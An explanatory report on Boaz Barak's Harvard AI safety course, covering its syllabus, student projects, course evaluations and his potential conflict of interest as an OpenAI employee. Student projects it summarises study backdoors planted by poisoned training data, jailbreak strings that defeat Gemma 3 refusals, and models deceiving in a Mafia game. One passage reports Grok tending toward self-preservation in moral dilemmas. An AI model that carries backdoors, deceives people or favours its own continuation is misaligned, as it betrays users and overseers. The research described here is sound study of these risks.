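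The syllabus fell short of the July plan in two respects. Software security is the only lecture topic drawn from the other fields that Barak wanted to learn from. The lectures were also less technical than the planned 80 percent. Six of the 13 weeks were technical, covering training methods, security, specifications, capabilities versus safety, scheming and interpretability. Including the week on self-improvement, where much of the reading was economics, brings the total to seven, or 54 percent. The remaining weeks covered content policies, the economy, emotional reliance on AI, military uses and the future in general. The assignments, however, were almost entirely technical.

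In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), posted on September 27 after four lectures, Barak wrote that the projects were technical but the lectures were sometimes more "philosophical", and that he always fears students learn less from such lectures. He described the course as a "tasting menu" in which no topic gets much depth, and was not sure he wanted to change this. He was happier with the weekly experiments, in which a group of students tried something related to the lecture and reported what happened, including dead ends. He had also wanted to learn something himself, and wrote that the discussion of the students' own specifications was so good that it might influence his thinking about OpenAI's.

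### Replication as coursework

The course staff received 274 interest forms and chose students based on their homework, interest and background. About 65 enrolled, and each did two projects. For the smaller one, students reproduced one of five papers with a change, such as a different model or dataset. For the final project, most worked in groups of two to four, either extending a replication or attempting new research. They then wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. Each group could claim about $500 for computing, though most spent far less.

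The head teaching assistant came to think that checking published results is a good role for universities, because many safety papers report that a method worked without exploring when it fails. Several of the 19 projects in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) checked published results. One group tested Anthropic's finding that a model can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have inserted into its internal activity. They reproduced it in a small open model, which named the concept 20 percent of the time, but the result was fragile when they changed the prompt. The model was better at judging the strength of the inserted signal, with up to 70 percent accuracy.

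Students on another project measured how much poisoned training data it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They fine-tuned 175 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model with 16 different proportions of poisoned data. The backdoor worked half the time when 3.6 percent of the data was poisoned. Near that threshold, identical data produced a backdoor in some training runs but not in others, so finding no backdoor in one trained model does not show that the data is safe.

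Two projects addressed Barak's question about scale and reached opposite answers. One group attacked Google's Gemma 3 models with strings of text designed to defeat their refusals, and found that versions with 1 to 4 billion parameters were vulnerable while those with 12 billion or more resisted. A second group had models play the party game Mafia, in which some players must hide their role, and concluded that larger models are better at deceiving. These one-month projects covered too few models to establish a trend, but they showed how experiments could test his question.

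### What the students reported

In Harvard's course evaluation (2025), 35 students rated the course 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with a department mean of 3.99, and 23 of them rated it excellent. Barak scored 4.75 for generating enthusiasm. The lowest average was 3.59, for feedback on students' work, slightly below the department's 3.68. Students also complained that the staff announced the projects late and spread the course over too many platforms.

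Student feedback supports Barak's worry about depth. Four of the suggestions for improvement were for more technical material, including more on interpretability, an expanded version of the second week's lecture on training methods, and problem sets. The prerequisites had included proofs, probability and information theory, but one student wrote that the course "doesn't use any real math". Another told future students not to expect to learn more machine learning, "but expect to yap about it for a bit". Some classmates disagreed, and one listed "very technical" among the course's strengths. Still, none of the 32 who rated the difficulty found the course very difficult, and ten called it easy or very easy. Students spent an average of about five and a half hours a week on it outside class.

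When Barak asked for suggestions in July, a commenter warned him that many students would conclude that AGI was coming and want advice about their lives. In the course evaluation, 32 students answered a question about whether the course had affected their plans for study or work. Eighteen said "quite a bit" or "very much so", eight said moderately, five somewhat, and one not at all. The question did not cover how their plans had changed. In the written comments, one student was more determined to work on safety. Another, who studied capabilities, now thought it important to keep up with safety research, because the same methods can make models better as well as safer. A third had enjoyed the course but had not changed research interests.

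Students adopted some of Barak's views and not others. One used to see interpretability as the way to safety but now saw other routes. When asked which questions matter most, another wrote "how do we ensure that AIs grow to love human beings?", which is close to the goal Barak rejects.

These figures come from about half of an unusual class. To apply, students had replicated a research paper during the summer, and the staff had chosen among them. Their ratings are good evidence that the format suits motivated students with some experience, but weak evidence about anyone else. The comparison with the department mean is also rough, because that mean includes courses that students don't have to compete to enter. If the 30 students who gave no overall rating had averaged about 3.5, the class as a whole would have matched the department. Such an average is possible, since 3.5 is midway between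 "good" and "very good". Even if nobody else felt a substantial effect on their plans, the 18 students who reported one are 28 percent of the class. But nobody surveyed the students before the course, and people often choose courses in fields they already lean toward.

### The second run

Barak reordered the course for fall 2026. The table compares the first six lectures of each year, using the 2025 syllabus and the 2026 notes on his blog.

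| Lecture | Fall 2025 | Fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Introduction |
| 2 | Modern LLM training | Cyber capabilities |
| 3 | Adversarial robustness and security | Modern LLM training and inference |
| 4 | Model specifications and compliance | Recursive self-improvement and AI trajectories |
| 5 | Content policies | Economics of AI |
| 6 | Recursive self-improvement | Grading, reward hacking and alignment |

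The course now turns much earlier to what AI can do and how fast it may change the world. Economics moved from the ninth week to the fifth, and reward hacking moved from the eighth to the sixth, alongside the problem of grading. Specifications were the topic of the fourth week in 2025, but by October 8, 2026, no lecture title had included them. The new order does not clearly meet the requests for more technical depth, since self-improvement and economics were among the less technical subjects of the first run.

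Guests gave four of these six lectures, compared with two of the first six in 2025. They included the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, as well as Daniel Kokotajlo, who spoke in the session on self-improvement and is a co-author of *AI 2027*, which the first class had only read. In 2025, student posts about the course were to go on LessWrong, where many people interested in safety would see them, according to Windows on Theory's *CS 2881* (2025). In 2026, teams of three to six students write notes on each lecture for Barak's own blog. Windows on Theory's *ML Theory seminar* page links to experiment code for the economics lecture, so at least some student experiments have continued.

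## Teaching AI safety while employed by OpenAI

### What Barak disclosed

Barak's disclosures became more specific during 2025. In January he opened *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* by stating that the opinions were his own, not those of his employer or colleagues. At the end he thanked three people for comments, while noting that they did not necessarily endorse any of it: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Alec Radford, who led the work on the company's first GPT models; and Wojciech Zaremba. Barak mentioned that he was on the Harvard faculty but did not name OpenAI, so readers had to know where else he worked or recognize the names to see the connection. Such a disclaimer keeps readers from attributing an author's views to the company, but it does not help them judge whether the company has influenced those views.

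In his July course introduction on Windows on Theory, Barak referred applicants to this essay and his June one. The course website had a fuller statement, under the heading of a potential conflict of interest, which told students that he was also a member of the technical staff at OpenAI. He wrote that the class would discuss models from several providers and encouraged students to use several in their own work. Students uneasy about the conflict could contact him, the other course staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. He added that he would see it as a great success if graduates of the course worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

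This disclosure is better than January's because it names the company and gives students someone to complain to who does not work for Barak. But he did not say in the notice how OpenAI pays him or whether he owns OpenAI shares. Shares would give him a stake in the company's reputation in addition to his salary.

On September 27 Barak raised the subject again on LessWrong, where he posts as boazbarak. He called the potential conflict obvious and wrote that he was trying to keep the course from presenting only an OpenAI perspective. He said he was not yet sure how well he was doing this, but expected the students to tell him in the end.

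Harvard's course evaluation included three questions written for this class, on students' plans, their views of AI safety and the issues they found most important. None concerned OpenAI, so a student who had noticed a bias had to bring it up unprompted.

Barak has kept up the disclaimers since. His public biography names both jobs, and in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he wrote that his opinions represented neither OpenAI nor Harvard. In a March 2026 post about mass surveillance, he wrote that if it were up to him, AI companies would work first on purely beneficial uses such as science, healthcare and education.

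Harvard does not appear to have commented publicly on how it manages the conflict in Barak's case. By creating the Catalyst title, the university accepted that a professor may hold a company job while teaching, but that does not settle what safeguards a course needs when it covers that company.

### Topics and guest speakers

In September Barak said that he knew two subjects more deeply than others, deliberative alignment and the Model Spec, both of which are OpenAI's work. Before the lecture on training methods, he assigned five papers, including the deliberative alignment paper, which he co-wrote. Of the other four, one also came from OpenAI, two from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from Anthropic. For the week on specifications, he planned an experiment on how well models follow the Model Spec.

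None of this is strong evidence of favoritism. OpenAI developed much of the standard training method, and a course on alignment could hardly leave out specifications. The company's influence is easier to see in the speakers for two other lectures. Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI, was the only guest scheduled for the lecture on content policies, and Ronnie Chatterji, the company's chief economist, was the only one scheduled for the lecture on economic effects. Interpretability researchers usually present results that other laboratories can try to repeat, but someone who lectures on a company's content rules or the economic effects of its products is discussing matters in which the company has a direct interest. Students need to hear from people without that interest too.

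The table counts the known guests by employer. The 2025 figures include the ten guests on the schedule and Joel Becker, whom Barak listed as confirmed in a LessWrong comment. Becker is from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. The 2026 figures use each guest's last known employer.

| Employer | Fall 2025 | Fall 2026, to October 8 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 |
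| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 0 | 1 |
| Safety, testing and forecasting groups | 3 | 1 |
| Universities | 0 | 2 |
| Independent media | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI therefore supplied four of the 11 known guests in 2025, more than any other employer. The four were Reslan, Chatterji, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao. Baker and Gao shared the interpretability session with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. The count of guests may be incomplete, because one student praised "the economists' presentations" in the evaluation and the schedule lists only one economist, Chatterji.

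A commenter on the September post was surprised that Barak found OpenAI speakers easier to get, since many AI safety programs attract speakers from across the field and cold emails often work. Barak replied by listing seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI. He explained that his OpenAI colleagues accepted invitations more often and that he had "insider knowledge" of who would suit the course. He wanted each lecture to build on what the students had already seen, rather than repeat a talk the speaker had given elsewhere. This goal is good for teaching, but it also favors people he already knows.

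Barak, who lectured most and isn't counted among the guests, also works for OpenAI. Ten of the 13 sessions on the 2025 schedule list no lecturer from outside the company, or nine if Becker spoke in one of them. One of the ten was the last class, which Barak set aside for student presentations and discussion. Students still heard about most subjects from someone who worked for OpenAI.

The second run has started differently. According to the lecture notes on Windows on Theory (2026), six guests had spoken by October 8. Nicholas Carlini, who had lectured in 2025 as an Anthropic researcher, returned to discuss AI and hacking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and has since criticized it, works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He shared a session with Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast. Stanford professors Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, both economists,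 covered the subject that OpenAI's chief economist had covered the year before.

The sixth was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The AI newsletter Obsolete reported that he left for Anthropic in August 2024 and in February 2025 joined Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati.

None of the first six guests in 2026 was a known OpenAI employee, though two used to be. OpenAI speakers may still appear later in the course, since three of the four in 2025 came after mid-October. The wider range of employers is a clearer change. In 2025, all three guests in the first six lectures worked for AI developers, compared with only two of the first six guests in 2026.

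### Room for criticism

The sharpest complaint in Harvard's course evaluation came from a student who wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student considered much of this work speculative and full of problems, and wanted far more whole-class discussion, including challenges to the guests about their research. For example, the student wrote, Barak kept mentioning critics of language models' climate impact, with whom he partly disagrees, but never held a class discussion about the issue.

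The student also blamed the recordings. The staff put almost every class on YouTube, which the student called "one way to make sure discussions will never become too controversial". Barak had promised on the course website to honor outside speakers' requests not to record their talks, but he made no similar offer to students. He did note that the fixed camera might not capture discussions well. The student said the room also hindered discussion, because those sitting at its group tables could not easily see the rest of the class.

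When a company employee teaches a course about the company's field, public recordings let outsiders check what the employee teaches, an advantage the student did not mention. But students may speak less freely if a future employer can watch them. Recording the lecture but not the discussion would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the problem.

Of the 29 students who answered, 27 agreed or strongly agreed that they felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics in the course, and the mean rating was 4.52 out of 5. On another question, 29 of 31 students agreed that most classmates listened with an open mind. One student wrote that people's willingness to share personal views had made it possible to discuss controversial subjects politely.

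These ratings address only part of the complaint, because a student can feel free to object in a course that gives little time to objections or assigns few critics of the industry. The complaint about "gospel" appears twice in the evaluation in nearly the same words, so it probably came from one person. But others also wanted more debate. The head teaching assistant ran a separate anonymous survey, which got 21 responses, and reported a fairly strong desire for more time to question guests and challenge contested claims. A few respondents also thought that recording had discouraged candor. The teaching assistant used ChatGPT to summarize the responses, so it is hard to tell how many students held each view, and some may have answered both the survey and the evaluation.

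Other students valued the course because of Barak's second job. One praised his "candid perspective", and another wrote that the class gave a sense of the conversations inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Chooi, who wrote notes on the opening lecture with Siwek and Wang, said one reason for enrolling was that Barak is "an industry expert in AI safety". The student who complained about "gospel" also recommended the course to anyone interested in how the technology industry thinks about safety, but warned that people who wanted to form their own opinion might find it frustrating.

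Barak's notice does not address this complaint. He promised students access to models from several providers and welcomed careers at competing companies, which guards against favoring OpenAI over its rivals. But the student objected to the influence of the whole industry, which a guest from Anthropic or Google DeepMind does little to reduce. Eight of the 11 known guests in 2025 worked for companies that develop AI. The other three came from Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which study AI risks but do not build the leading systems. The economists and Kokotajlo in 2026 are a more direct answer to the complaint than another company researcher would have been.

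### Recruitment, money and time

The course could serve as a recruiting channel for OpenAI, since the staff select strong students and introduce them to the company's researchers. Barak publicly welcomed other careers, and none of the students' written comments mentions pressure to join OpenAI. Several students wrote that they now wanted to work on AI safety, but Harvard did not ask where. Only data on where former students take jobs could show whether OpenAI has gained more from the course than other employers have.

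In an op-ed for The Harvard Crimson's 2026 commencement issue, which he introduced in Windows on Theory's *AI is a Meteor. Don’t be a Dinosaur* (2026), Barak also urged graduates to use AI as much as they could. He named OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and mentioned products from startups he hadn't heard of. He told graduates to embrace AI as a technology but "treat it critically as citizens". As in the notice, he was fair to OpenAI's competitors, but all of these companies benefit when more people use AI.

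In the course evaluation, one student thanked Barak for "providing OpenAI credits and compute reimbursements". The credits let students run OpenAI's models without paying. The head teaching assistant wrote that Barak provided the reimbursements, which included about $50 per group for the midterm project. Neither said whether the money came from OpenAI, Harvard, a research grant or Barak himself.

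The cash sums were small. If all 19 final projects had used their full allowance of about $500 each, the total cost would have been about $9,500. If all 274 people who filled out an interest form had claimed the full $40 for homework zero, that would have added about $11,000.

Credits could matter more by steering students toward OpenAI's models, but the final projects show little sign of this. Seven of the 19 project summaries on Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) name the models that students used. Four name versions of Meta's Llama, and only one names an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, which the students compared with a Llama model. Much of the work required access to a model's internal workings, which is possible with Llama because Meta lets people download it. Other groups compared several companies' models, and one reported that Claude tended toward altruism in moral dilemmas, whereas xAI's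 Grok tended toward self-preservation.

None of the 19 summaries describes a test of deliberative alignment, although students did check one of Anthropic's findings. If students retested OpenAI's safety methods, that would be better evidence than any notice that the course allows criticism of the company. But deliberative alignment would be hard to retest because OpenAI did not release the policies and data behind it.

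A second job also takes time. Students rated Barak below the department mean for being accessible outside class (4.04 vs. 4.27) and for giving useful feedback on assignments (3.94 vs. 4.37). One wrote that he seemed "checked-out" from about the middle of the semester, kept few office hours and changed topics and readings less than a week before class. Another recommended his office hours and called them relaxed. Only 24 students rated his accessibility and 16 his feedback, and none of them blamed OpenAI, so the lower scores may have other causes. His overall rating was 4.55, above the department's 4.40.

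### Self-improving AI and the decision to work in a lab

After the first run, a LessWrong reader welcomed the course but worried about its closeness to OpenAI. The reader noted that OpenAI had written on its alignment blog that it wanted to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. The reader considered this about as dangerous as building mirror bacteria, and feared that courses like Barak's would dismiss such concerns and focus on immediate harms that could embarrass AI companies.

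Barak did include the subject, but most of the readings he listed for it in 2025 concern how quickly AI could speed up its own development and how this might affect economic growth. Judging by their titles, few address whether a company should try to build such a system at all, which was the reader's concern. In 2026, the course brought in Kokotajlo for the same topic, which he has long warned about.

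Someone replied that closeness to OpenAI doesn't have to be a problem if the instructor makes clear that working for a leading AI company is controversial, or at least that many reasonable people consider these companies highly irresponsible. This person was fairly confident that Barak had handled this reasonably. They were more worried that academic computer science selects against people who are more alarmed about AI, so such people rarely get to teach these courses.

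This is a stricter standard than disclosure. In his notice, Barak told students that his job might affect his teaching, but he did not mention that some people object to anyone doing that job. He could meet the standard by assigning a strong argument against working at OpenAI and answering it in class.

Barak defended work on making current models safer in a LessWrong discussion before June 2026. He was responding to the idea that such work could be counterproductive, because a harmful but limited accident would serve as a "warning shot" and lead people to take the danger seriously. Barak admitted that he was "obviously biased" as a member of OpenAI's alignment team, but said he had long distrusted any plan to make things worse now so that they will be better later. He wrote that people who try this usually manage only to make things worse, and that nobody can control how much harm the next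 accident would do.

He also argued that researchers learn more inside a lab, and compared this to two kinds of reinforcement learning. An AI system can learn off-policy, from records of what others did, or on-policy, from the results of its own actions. Barak thought that someone who could read all of a lab's internal information would still learn less than someone who could run experiments there or question the people who had. This supports having him as a teacher, since students can question him about work they could not do themselves. It also supports the request for more discussion, because students who only listen to a lecture don't get to question him.

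Barak did not claim that AI companies are the best place for every safety researcher. He advised people to choose work with a measurable benefit within about a year, because anything later is extremely uncertain. He acknowledged that outsiders might think OpenAI's safety staff had little power, but said it did not feel that way inside the company. He did not expect outsiders to take his word for it and hoped the company would show improvement through its actions.

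Outsiders had reasons for doubt. In April 2025 Obsolete described an exodus of leaders and safety staff from OpenAI over the previous year. Schulman had led its alignment work before leaving, and its safety lead, Lilian Weng, left three months later. In May 2024 the company had disbanded its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. Barak joined before these departures and stayed, so he has seen the company from inside both before and after them. But people who stay at a company are also more likely than those who leave to think well of it.

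Barak's argument about warning shots is convincing against anyone who wants today's models to be less safe. The reader who worried about self-improving AI objected instead that OpenAI should not be building it. A safety researcher could make each new model safer and still help OpenAI build self-improving AI, by making the company's products easier to sell or its plans easier to defend. Barak's test of measurable benefit within a year would count the safer models but miss most of this harm, which would come later.
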